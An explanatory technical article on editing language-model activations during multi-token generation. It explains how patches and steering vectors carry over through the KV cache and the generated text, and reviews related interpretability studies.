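# Editing a language model's activations across several generated tokens

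## How does a language model generate text, and what is an activation edit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network also produces many intermediate vectors, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work inside, change some of these vectors while a model runs to find out which activations matter for the output, and sometimes to control the output. This is simplest when the model has only one token to produce. Most uses of language models require hundreds of tokens, and editing is then more complicated because every new token depends on the earlier ones and on results that the software has stored along the way.

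### From a prompt to new tokens

A language model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, derive this from the chain rule of probability. With $w_k$ for the $k$-th of $n$ tokens and $w_{<k}$ for all the tokens before it, the product is

$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_{<k}).$$

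To generate text, the software runs the network on the text so far, picks the next token from the resulting probability distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a model receives the prompt "The cat sat on" and continues it with "the", "mat" and a full stop. We call these three tokens $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token, though real models can split a word into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

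The first forward pass, called prefill, processes all four prompt tokens at once. At each position it predicts the next token, such as what might follow "The" or "The cat". The prompt already contains the next token for the first three positions, so the software ignores those predictions and picks $y_1$ from the prediction at position 4. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, participants were puzzled that a model predicts at every position and not only at the end.

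After prefill come the decoding steps. Each is one forward pass that processes only the newest token and yields the next one.

| Forward pass | Tokens processed | Position | Token this pass yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The, cat, sat, on | 1 to 4 | $y_1$ = "the" |
| Decoding step 1 | $y_1$ = "the" | 5 | $y_2$ = "mat" |
| Decoding step 2 | $y_2$ = "mat" | 6 | $y_3$ = "." |

Three new tokens therefore take three passes, one prefill and two decoding steps. The full stop is now part of the text, but the network has not processed it yet. A third decoding step would process it at position 7 and yield $y_4$.

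The table also shows that the model chooses each token $y_t$ while processing the token before it, which for $y_1$ is the last token of the prompt. An edit at the position of $y_t$ itself is therefore too late to change $y_t$ and can affect $y_{t+1}$ at the earliest. For example, the model chooses "mat" while processing "the" at position 5, so changing "mat" requires an edit at position 5 or earlier. Changing "the", the first generated token, requires an edit during prefill, so an edit that acts only in decoding steps cannot change it.

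*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tries to change the tense and aspect of the verbs a model writes, and its edits worked best just before the generated verb. This result is consistent with the offset, which follows from the model's architecture. The token to edit is usually the one just before the token a researcher wants to change.

### The residual stream and attention

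In a forward pass, the network first turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then refines the vector at each position. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each position has its own. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream at a position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

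A layer has two parts. The feedforward network works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and it does so through three vectors per position, which the layer obtains by multiplying the residual stream $x$ (after a rescaling step) by three fixed matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q,\qquad k_j = x_j W_K,\qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

These are the query, the key and the value. For position $i$, a single attention head computes

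$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ sets the weight $a_{ij}$, and the value $v_j$ is what position $i$ then receives from position $j$. A layer has several heads with matrices of their own; it multiplies their outputs by a further matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that word order counts.

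The condition $j \le i$ under the sums is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. When the model processes "mat" at position 6, anything it uses from "cat" must come through the keys and values at position 2.

### The KV cache

Decoding step 2 needs the keys and values of positions 1 to 5 but not their queries, since it makes a prediction only at position 6. The software therefore keeps all keys and values from earlier passes, in every layer, in a store called the KV cache, and adds one new pair per head at each step. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the cache for layer $l$ after $T$ tokens as $\{K^{(l)}_{1:T}, V^{(l)}_{1:T}\}$. The cache takes a lot of memory, about 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. In exchange, the computation for attention at each step grows in proportion to the length of the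 text rather than with the square of the length, according to Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for the Transformers software library.

The alternative is full recomputation, in which the network processes the whole sequence again at every step. In an unedited model, both methods give the same answer because of the causal mask. Before the first layer, the vector at position 2 depends only on the token "cat" (and, in some models, on the position number). In the first layer, attention at position 2 uses only positions 1 and 2, and the feedforward network uses only position 2, so the result cannot depend on later tokens. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Appending "mat" at position 6 therefore does not change the keys and values at positions 1 to 5, and recomputing them would give the stored numbers again.

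This argument holds only if every pass applies the same computation to the same tokens. A temporary edit breaks that condition, so whether the software stores or recomputes earlier results can matter a great deal.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested the unedited case. They had six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters each generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once with full recomputation. Each model produced the same tokens both ways, and recomputation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The test was narrow because it used a single prompt, a request to explain why the sky is blue, and greedy decoding, which hides any numerical difference too small to change the top-ranked token. Thirty tokens also leave little room for small differences to grow.

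In Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, which reaches back only a limited number of tokens. Gemma passed the 30-token test. But when Qasim and colleagues evaluated it on a multiple-choice benchmark with a cache-free procedure that rebuilt keys and values layer by layer, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. They attribute the drop to position and masking rules that the procedure skipped. The drop shows how easily a custom generation loop can go wrong, but the fault seems to lie in that procedure and not in recomputation itself, since plain recomputation had matched the cache on the same model.

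Rounding can also change the result. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that GPU programs may add numbers in a different order when the shape of the computation changes. Processing one token against a cache has a different shape from processing a whole sequence, so the two may give different results.

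It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached and uncached generation on school mathematics problems, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic. They report that all 31,500 pairs of outputs diverged within 128 tokens, even under greedy decoding. But in their control experiment, over 32 steps, 16-bit arithmetic changed tokens at a rate of only about 1%, and 32-bit arithmetic changed none. Even if the 1% is a rate per token and tokens change independently, roughly a quarter of 128-token outputs should be unchanged. Rounding at the control's rate therefore cannot explain 100% divergence, and the control is probably the better guide. The consequence for editing experiments is modest: the edited and unedited runs should use the same precision and the same kind of generation, both cached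 or both recomputed. Otherwise a token changed by rounding may be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

### Patching and steering

An activation edit is any deliberate change to an internal vector during a forward pass. The usual tool is a hook, a function that is attached to a layer and runs each time the layer produces its output. A hook can record the output or change it before the next layer receives it. The two common kinds of edit are patching and steering.

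A patch replaces an activation with one from another run. The run that supplies the value is the source run and the run that receives it is the target run. For the residual stream $h$ at layer $l$ and position $i$,

$$h^{\text{target}}_{l,i} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{l,i}.$$

Lincroft and colleagues, whose software lets people try this in a browser without programming experience, use the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". Their source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris". The experiment takes three forward passes. The first runs the source prompt and records its activations, and the second runs the target prompt unchanged. The third runs the target prompt again, but replaces its vector at layer 20 with the source run's layer-20 vector from the token "Tower". The model now answers "Paris", so that one vector was enough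 to change the answer, at least for this pair of prompts. If the model had still answered "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat such a patch across many layers, positions and prompt pairs before drawing a conclusion.

To locate something in a model, a patch must replace only a small part of the model's state. Qasim and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream of a prompt about the language of France with that of a prompt about the capital of Australia. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the unedited run on the Australia prompt. The architecture guarantees this, because once the whole state at a layer comes from the Australia prompt, nothing from the France prompt is left to influence the answer.

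Steering does not replace the activation. It adds a fixed direction, the steering vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i} + \alpha v_l.$$

Adding a steering vector leaves the rest of the activation in place and doesn't require a source run alongside the target run. For instance, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering vectors that point from one emotion towards another. Hooks on three layers add these vectors to the residual stream at every decoding step until generation ends. This is called a per-step edit because it is repeated at each step. A one-shot edit is made once, and the model then continues generating without further edits.

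In the Colosseum example, the two prompts differ only where the researcher changed them, and the experiment ends after one prediction, when the researcher compares the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". When the model generates many tokens, the experiment continues past that point. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) defines a patch by its layer and generation step. The source and target are two runs of the same prompt, one of which went wrong, and the patch replaces the residual stream at the newest token only. The model then continues generating from the patched state. If the patch changes the next token, the following decoding step takes the new token as input, adds its keys and values to the cache, and predicts the token after it. Ten tokens later, the edited and unedited outputs may differ because of the changed vector itself, because of cached keys and values computed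 from it, or because the model has been processing different tokens since the patch.

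## What does editing one token's activation change at later tokens?

In the comments under an early blog post on steering, a reader asked whether the modified activations stay in place for the next token's forward pass, and whether it matters if they do. The author replied that they added the steering vector at every position after the prompt, but did not say whether any part of an edit carries over to the next token.

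The layers above the edit compute keys and values from the edited vector, and the software stores them in the KV cache. Later tokens attend to them whether or not the hook is still there. The edited vector itself lasts only for its forward pass, and each decoding step builds a new residual stream from the newest token.

Suppose a model with 32 layers is given the prompt "The cat sat on", and a hook on the output of layer 20 changes the residual stream at "on", position 4, during prefill. Layers 1 to 20 have already computed their keys and values for that position, so these entries are the same as in an unedited run. Layer 21 receives the changed vector, so its keys and values for position 4 change. Its output changes too, which changes the keys and values of layer 22, and so on up to layer 32. In general, editing the output of layer $L$ changes the stored keys and values above $L$, but not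 those at $L$ or below. Editing the input of layer $L$ instead also changes the keys and values of layer $L$.

The next pass processes "the" at position 5. Up to layer 20, its attention reads only unaltered cache entries. From layer 21 upwards, it also reads the altered keys and values at position 4. Removing the hook after prefill doesn't change this, because ordinary decoding never recomputes old cache entries. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes the edit's effect as spreading vertically, through the layers above the edit, and horizontally, into later tokens.

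Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran an experiment that depends on this persistence. They fixed the text of a conversation's first turn. While a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters processed that turn, they added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread or death, in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether a concept had been injected, and measured the probability of "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how such information could reach the model, that probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the injection's later effect depended heavily on the prompt. The injection also shifted answers to some unrelated trick questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, which makes it harder to say that the model was introspecting.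 Either shift is good evidence of persistence, because the text was the same with and without the injection and no steering was active when the model answered.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports a similar result for models changed by fine-tuning rather than by a hook. In its tasks, reusing a KV cache could transfer or remove conventions and dispositions.

### Direct effect, cache effect and text effect

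An edit can influence which token the model chooses in three ways. The direct effect comes from an edit at the current position, which changes the vector the model uses to predict the next token. The cache effect comes from edits at earlier positions, which change the keys and values that the current position reads. The text effect also comes from earlier edits, but through the tokens they caused the model to write.

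Suppose the edit at "on" makes the model continue with "a" instead of "the". On the next pass, position 5 holds a different token and starts from a different vector, so its keys and values can change in every layer, including layers 1 to 20, which the cache effect cannot reach. If someone copies "The cat sat on a" into an unedited model with an empty cache, the cache effect is gone, but the text effect remains because the model still continues from "a".

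If the text stays the same, a hook at a single layer receives the vector that the unedited model would have produced, because the edits don't affect any computation before the hook. For example, steering after layer 20 at position 4 can't change the vector that the hook receives at position 5 unless it changes the text. With a second hook after layer 25, that hook receives a vector already changed by the edits after layer 20, both directly at the same position and through the cache from earlier positions.

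The timing of an edit determines how it can affect later tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer only a few prompt tokens, during prefill, and say that their method works mainly by implicitly editing the KV cache. If they edit the last prompt token, the edit also directly affects the first generated token. From the second generated token on, only the cache and text effects remain.

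An edit at one token can affect later tokens through the generated text or through the cached activations, and it is often hard to tell which from the output alone. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) edits the last prompt token, or a short span starting there, and finds that this can change behaviour much later in the answer. The paper says its behavioural experiments do not show whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the influence forward. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separates a "text channel" from a "hidden-state channel" by holding the text fixed, and finds that the cache alone shifted later choices in five of seven models. But the cache effect can be very small, as *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found for edits at paragraph breaks.

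### Why caching can change an edited run

In an unedited model, the KV cache saves time without changing the output, apart from rounding differences. With an edit, whether the cache changes the output depends on whether the software would apply the same edits to the earlier positions if it recomputed them.

Suppose the software uses a cache and the hook edits the newest token's activation at each step, starting with "on" at position 4. When the model processes "mat" at position 6, the layers above the hook read cache entries for positions 4 and 5 that were computed from edited vectors. Recomputing the whole sequence gives the same result if the hook applies the same edits at positions 4, 5 and 6. The two runs match below the hook because the edits don't affect those layers. At the hook, both runs make the same changes to the same vectors, so they also match above it.

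If the recomputing run edits only the last position, the result is different. When it processes the sequence up to "mat", it edits position 6 but recomputes positions 4 and 5 without an edit, so the earlier edits affect the result only through the text they caused. This mistake is easy to make because the same line of code, which changes "the last position", preserves the earlier edits only when the run uses a cache.

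Recomputing earlier positions matches the cached run exactly only if each position also gets the edit it originally received. Suppose the steering strength halves on every pass, so that with a cache, positions 4, 5 and 6 get edits of strength 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Without a cache, a hook that applies the current strength to all three positions would give each of them 1/4 on the third pass, making the edits at positions 4 and 5 weaker than in the cached run.

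The difference between cached and recomputed runs is clearest when the edit is made only once. If a hook edits position 4 during one pass and is then removed, a cached run keeps the edit's effect in the cache. A recomputed run processes position 4 again without the edit on the next pass, so the only remaining effect is the token that the edit helped to choose.

| How the model generates | Positions with an edit when "mat" is the newest token | Routes open for the next token |
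|---|---|---|
| Cache, edit at each newest token | 4, 5, 6 | Direct, cache, text |
| Recomputation, edits at position 4 and all later ones | 4, 5, 6 | Direct, cache, text |
| Recomputation, edit at the last position only | 6 | Direct, text |
| Cache, one-shot edit at position 4 | 4 | Cache, text |
| Recomputation, one-shot edit at position 4 | None | Text |

The term "cache effect" still applies to the second row, even though it has no stored cache, because the later position attends to the same altered keys and values. The software recomputes them on every pass.

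Qasim and colleagues call the KV cache redundant because each layer's keys and values can be computed exactly from the residual stream that enters it. In an edited run, they can still be computed from the edited residual stream, but not from the text alone, because the text doesn't record the edit. If a chat program discards the cache between turns and reprocesses the conversation without the editing hook, it therefore removes the cache effect, and only the text effect carries over to the next answer.

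The same problem arises when generation is sped up by spending less computation on some tokens. A step that skips layers or leaves out attention heads stores less accurate keys and values, which later steps read. *Compute Where it Counts* (2026) calls this "KV-pollution" and addresses it by running the full model over the most recent tokens at regular intervals, which rebuilds their cache entries without changing the text. Doing the same to a steered run, with the edits turned off, would remove the effect that edits at those tokens have through the cache, but not the effect they have through the generated text.

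### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. The prompt has four tokens, and the edit has size 1 along one direction, starting at the last prompt token. A single attention head in the next layer gives equal weight to every position it can attend to. We assume that this head passes the edit on at its original size and that all runs contain the same text, so there is no text effect.

We count the forward passes with prefill as pass 1, so pass $t$ yields token $y_t$ and its newest position can see $t+3$ positions. If edits persist, $t$ of those positions carry an edit of size 1. The average over all visible positions, which is the head's output, therefore shifts by

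$$\frac{t}{t+3}.$$

If only the newest position is edited, the shift is $1/(t+3)$. The shift is the same for a one-shot edit at the last prompt token, because that also leaves only one visible position edited.

| Pass | Visible positions | Edit at each newest token, with cache | Edit at the newest position only, recomputed | One-shot edit, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
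| 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 23 | 20/23 | 1/23 | 1/23 |

The last two columns are equal, but the total shifts in the two experiments are very different. The head only adds its output to the residual stream. If the hook has just edited the current position, the stream there already contains the edit itself, a shift of +1. With a one-shot edit, this +1 is absent after pass 1. On pass 3, the total shift at the current position after the head's update is therefore 1.5 for the per-step edit with a cache, about 1.17 for the edit at the newest position only, and about 0.17 for the one-shot edit.

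The total of 1.5 is the sum of a direct effect and a cache effect. The direct effect is the +1 plus the 1/6 that the current position receives from itself, or about 1.17. The cache effect is the other 2/6, about 0.33, which comes from positions 4 and 5. By pass 20 the cache effect has grown to 19/23, or about 0.83, and the direct effect has fallen slightly to 1.04. In this example the cached edits never add more than the size of one edit, because attention averages over positions instead of summing them.

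A longer prompt slows this growth. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the edit again starts at the last one, the head's output on pass $t$ shifts by $t/(t+999)$ of one edit's size, or about 2% on pass 20. Editing fewer tokens also keeps the shift small. Vitenko's paragraph breaks make up 3% to 5% of all tokens, so equal attention would pass on at most 3% to 5% of one edit's size. This may partly explain why the cache effect was so small there, though real attention is far from equal.

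Could one strong edit stand in for many weak ones? With equal attention, a one-shot edit of size 3 shifts the head's output by 3/6 on pass 3, just like three edits of size 1. Zhu and Zhu prove a general version. If edits of strength $\lambda$ act at a set of positions $S$, the matching strength for a single edit at position $j$ is

$$\beta^{*}=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ before any edit. The match is exact if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged, and otherwise the error is bounded by a term that grows with the change an edit makes to the attention scores. They compared 128 edits of strength 0.1 with a single edit in OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Among the strengths they tried for the single edit, the predicted one came closest on average over 100 examples.

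However, the formula matches only one head's output for one query. In the example, the single edit would need to have size 3 on pass 3 and size 10 on pass 10, so no fixed strength matches throughout the answer. The single edit also lacks the +1 at the current position. Zhu and Zhu warn that the matching strength may not be the best for controlling behaviour, partly because repeated edits also change later representations.

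### Why real models depart from these numbers

The calculation above was simplified to a single layer. If a second layer follows the same assumptions, the per-step edit has already shifted the residual stream it reads at positions 4, 5 and 6 by 1.25, 1.40 and 1.50. On pass 3, the second layer's attention averages these shifts over six positions, giving about 0.69, compared with 0.50 in the first layer. If only the newest position is edited, the second layer's average is about 0.19.

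The one-shot edit gives about 0.27 in the second layer, up from 0.17 in the first, because positions 5 and 6 now carry some of the edit too, although no hook edited them. In the first layer, attention added information from position 4 to their residual streams, which the second layer uses to compute its keys and values. After many layers and tokens, the trace of a one-shot edit is therefore spread over many positions, and deleting only the edited token's cache entries would not remove all of it.

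Real layers also do more than average and add. The feedforward network is nonlinear, so doubling the shift at its input need not double the shift at its output. The rescaling step before each layer, in the form Qasim and colleagues give, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, so a large edit shrinks everything else. For example, Vitenko's full-strength edit adds a vector as long as the current state. If the two are at right angles, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original state, and after rescaling every original component is about 71% as large as it would have been without the edit. This changes the keys and values too, even where they have nothing to do with the steering direction.

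The other large simplification was holding attention weights fixed. An edit changes the keys at its position in the layers above, and at the newest position it also changes the query. If each edited position gets twice the attention weight of an unedited one, the three edited positions together receive 6/9 of the attention on pass 3, and the head's output shifts by about 0.67 instead of 0.50. The share of the three unedited prompt tokens, "The", "cat" and "sat", falls from half to a third. The edit therefore changes the output both by adding its own direction and by reducing the contribution of those tokens. If each edited position gets only half the weight of an unedited one, the shift falls to about 0.33 and the unedited tokens receive more attention.

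This coupling comes from the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one, so raising the weight at one position lowers the total weight at the others. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) avoids it by scaling only the values. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so changing one value changes only that position's contribution. An edit to the residual stream also changes the keys, which depend on the same vector, and so it can shift attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue that a shift from important tokens to less informative ones is a primary cause of the damage that steering does to reasoning and retrieval. Their method limits this shift by preserving the attention patterns on a small set of tokens that the model relies on.

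The worked example shows which positions contribute and whether the +1 is present, but it can't be used to predict how strong an effect will be in a given model.

### What happens if an edit acts twice on the same state?

Steering adds to a vector, patching replaces it, and a further kind of edit removes part of it. To remove a direction $u$ of length 1 from a state $h$, one subtracts the component of $h$ along $u$:

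$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

Researchers call this directional ablation. Zhu and Zhu point out that it can also be written as an addition along a direction, with a strength that depends on the current state. Ordinary steering uses the same strength in every state, which is why the two behave differently when repeated.

| Edit | After one application | After a second application |
|---|---|---|
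| Addition | $h+\alpha v$ | $h+2\alpha v$ |
| Replacement by a fixed vector $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| Full removal of $u$ | No component along $u$ | No component along $u$ |
| Removal of a fraction $\beta$ | $1-\beta$ of the component left | $(1-\beta)^2$ of the component left |

Replacement and full removal are idempotent, meaning that a second application changes nothing. Partial removal and addition are not idempotent. Removing half of a component twice leaves a quarter of it, and adding a vector twice can more than double the total change if the vector's size depends on the state. For example, Vitenko's full-strength edit adds a vector as long as the current state, so if the vector is at right angles to the original state, the second addition is about 41% longer than the first. COAST, one of the methods that Zhu and Zhu test, turns the state to a chosen angle from the steering direction and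 keeps its length, so a second application should change nothing.

With full recomputation, the hook edits position 4 on every pass, but the edits don't accumulate because each pass recomputes the activations from the tokens. On pass 20, the edit at position 4 still has size 1. Edits do accumulate if a program adds a vector to the same cached keys and values at every decoding step, because the cache keeps the previous additions. They also accumulate if someone attaches the same hook twice by mistake.

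Hooks on several layers are a more common case. The residual stream carries each addition to later layers, so three hooks that each add $\alpha v$ leave roughly $3\alpha v$ in the stream, ignoring what the layers in between do with it. Going from one steered layer to three at the same strength therefore also makes the edit much stronger. If a hook removes a direction at layer 20, layer 21 can write it back, so keeping the direction out takes a hook at every later layer as well. Repeating the removal doesn't compound the edit, since each hook removes only what has been added since the last one.

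The size of a removal also varies from token to token because it depends on how much of the component is present, which complicates comparisons. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) both steers along emotion directions and removes them. Its steering changes each activation by 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length. It compares its removals with removals of randomly chosen components, matched so that the average change is the same size. According to the paper, this controls for the size of the changes, but not for their direction or effects.

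During generation, the kind of edit determines how much of the earlier edits' influence remains. Suppose hooks after layers 20 and 25 edit the activations of each newest token. By layer 25, the vector at position 5 has picked up some of the edit at position 4 through the cache. Adding a vector at layer 25 leaves that contribution in place. Removing a direction deletes whatever part of the contribution lies along it, and replacing the whole vector discards all of it, although the layers above 25 will read the altered cache again.

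A replacement also discards any information the original vector held about the newest token. If the target run has just generated "a" where the source run generated "the", the patch puts a vector computed from "the" at position 5, but that position's keys and values in the layers below the patch are still computed from "a".

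## Where do the patched values come from once the two texts differ?

A steering vector stays the same regardless of what the model writes, but a patch needs a source value for every position it edits. In the Colosseum example, both prompts were fixed in advance, so the researcher could pick out the word "Tower" by hand. During generation, the source and target runs produce separate texts that soon differ in wording and often in length, so it is no longer obvious which source vector to use at each target token.

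Suppose the source prompt asks for two sentences about a dog, and the target prompt asks for two about a cat. The source run writes "The old dog slept. It snored." Without a patch, the target run writes "The cat slept. It purred." The simplest rule copies the activation at decoding step $t$ of the source run into step $t$ of the target run. This pairs the wrong tokens from step 2 onwards, because the source text has an extra word, "old".

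| Decoding step | Token in the target run | Token in the source run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | cat | old |
| 3 | slept | dog |
| 4 | . | slept |
| 5 | It | . |
| 6 | purred | It |
| 7 | . | snored |

At step 2, the target run processes "cat" and would normally predict a verb next. The patch inserts a vector computed from "old", which the source run used to predict "dog". If the patch is in a late layer, the target may well output "The cat dog". At step 4, the target has just ended its first sentence, and the patch inserts a vector that leads to another full stop. A researcher who sees garbled output can't tell whether the patched layer matters or the copying was misaligned.

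The table shows teacher forcing, in which the target run takes a fixed text as input. In free generation, the model takes its own sampled tokens as input, so the patches also change the target's text, which can hide the misalignment. In the extreme case, the vector after the last layer is patched at every decoding step. The next token depends only on that vector, so under greedy decoding the target run produces the source's text, "The old dog slept. It snored." The two texts then line up only because the target run copies the source run. When the patch is applied just below the last layer, a fluent continuation that resembles the source may also be little more than a copy.

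There are four main ways to choose the source values.

| Method | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patch once, then generate freely | One pair of matching positions, usually in the prompts | The result mixes cache and text effects |
| Copy source step $t$ into target step $t$ | Recordings of every source step | One extra word misaligns everything after it |
| Match positions by role | A rule that finds, say, nouns or sentence ends | A role can be missing, repeated or unclear |
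| Run both prompts on the same generated tokens | Two runs side by side, each with its own cache | The source run reads text it might never have written |

### Patching once and letting the model continue

A single patch avoids most of the problem, because the researcher can place it before the texts diverge. The cleanest example comes from recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks have no KV cache and store all their information about the input in one state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens and then repeat it. They patched part of the state vector at the end of the input, and the network generated its whole output from the altered state, with each generated token fed back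 in as input.

In a task where the network repeats its input, a patch that transfers only the first and third tokens from the source input "b m a n" to the target input "k d r c" should produce "b d a c". Such patches produced the expected sequence in essentially every test on networks with 1,024 units. They never did on networks with 64 units, although those networks repeated 97% of unpatched sequences correctly. The patches were designed for networks that store each token along its own directions in the vector, but the small networks stored tokens at different magnitudes. An edit designed for that format worked 87% of the time, so a patch can fail because it has the wrong form even when the information is present.

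A transformer is harder to interpret because its later tokens can attend to every prompt position, so after a patch at one position they can still use the others. Ordinary text also has no single correct continuation to compare with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) deal with this second difficulty by asking a model to complete a rhyming couplet and checking which rhyme the second line ends on, a measure that does not depend on the exact words.

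In one of their prompt pairs, the target prompt's first line ends in "fright" and the source prompt's ends in "fear". They patch the residual stream at either the last word or the newline that follows it, and then let the model write. After one successful patch, the second line was "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The researchers never need a source value for a generated token, because both patched positions are in the prompt. They match the positions by role, which takes some care because Gemma treats the comma and the newline as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one. The last word is therefore two positions before the newline in Gemma and one before it in the others.

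Ma and Rui used five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. The table gives the share of second lines that took the source's rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The last-word column is less informative than the newline column. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that word, so replacing its vectors in every layer is almost the same as running the source prompt, and the rates mostly measure how well each model can rhyme. The newline is the same token in both prompts, so a patch there can only transfer what the model has computed about the line before it. In Gemma-3-27B, this was enough to change the rhyme. In the 13 other models that Ma and Rui tested, the rate was 7% or lower.

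Patching one layer at a time shows roughly where the effect shifts from the last word to the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, the last-word patch loses most of its effect around layer 30, while the newline patch rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They computed what these heads would output at the newline if only the last word's vector came from the source run, then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unedited target run. This produced the source's rhyme 57% of the time. Randomly chosen heads produced it in none of the samples.

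In two further controls, Ma and Rui replaced the patched vector with zeros or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both gave rates near zero, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the rhyme. Ma and Rui report these controls for the last word but not for the newline. The newline result relies on the comparison with random heads and on a separate steering experiment, which found the same difference between the models.

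Five prompt pairs are enough to show a contrast this large on couplets of this kind, but not to estimate the rate precisely. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% interval for the average was 48% to 78%. The cause is also hard to identify because only one model showed the effect.

The changed rhyme shows that the vector at the newline can redirect a word the model writes about eight tokens later, but not that the model chose the word in advance. The patched newline remains in the cache, so the model could instead read it when it reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads this information or whether it matters only when a patch puts it there.

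### Copying between two runs of the same prompt

Runs of the same prompt stay identical until they sample different tokens. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* uses this to compare correct and wrong answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes answers "Naypyidaw" and sometimes, wrongly, "Yangon". The study sampled 61 prompts 20 times each and found 27 with at least two correct and two wrong outputs. It used eight of these for patching, with three trials per prompt, so each combination of layer, step and condition has 24 trials.

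The main experiment patches decoding step 1, where the model processes the first generated token. It compares four patch conditions with a baseline that samples from the prompt again without a patch.

| Source run | Target run | What the study counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same prompt | Wrong | Output becomes correct | 33.3% at the best layer |
| Wrong, same prompt | Correct | Output becomes wrong | 87.5% at the best layer |
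| Correct, different prompt | Wrong | Output becomes correct | 12.5% |
| Another wrong run, same prompt | Wrong | Output becomes correct | 12.5% |
| No patch | New sample | Output is correct | 10.4% |

Averaged over all layers, correction succeeded in 16.0% of trials and corruption in 68.5%. The paper concludes that a model falls into a hallucination easily but escapes with difficulty, and compares hallucination to a basin with steep sides.

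The corruption rate is hard to interpret because it has no control. Both control patches go into wrong runs, and the baseline measures how often the model is right. If only 10.4% of new samples were correct, the other 89.6% were wrong or unclassifiable without any patch. The paper does not give the natural rate of wrong answers for the eight prompts, but the counts in its appendix put it at about 55% for all 27. The average corruption rate of 68.5% may therefore mostly reflect how often the model gets these prompts wrong without a patch. The comparison is inexact because a target run that already has a correct first token is probably more likely to end correctly than a new sample. Patching one correct run with another correct run would have supplied the missing control.

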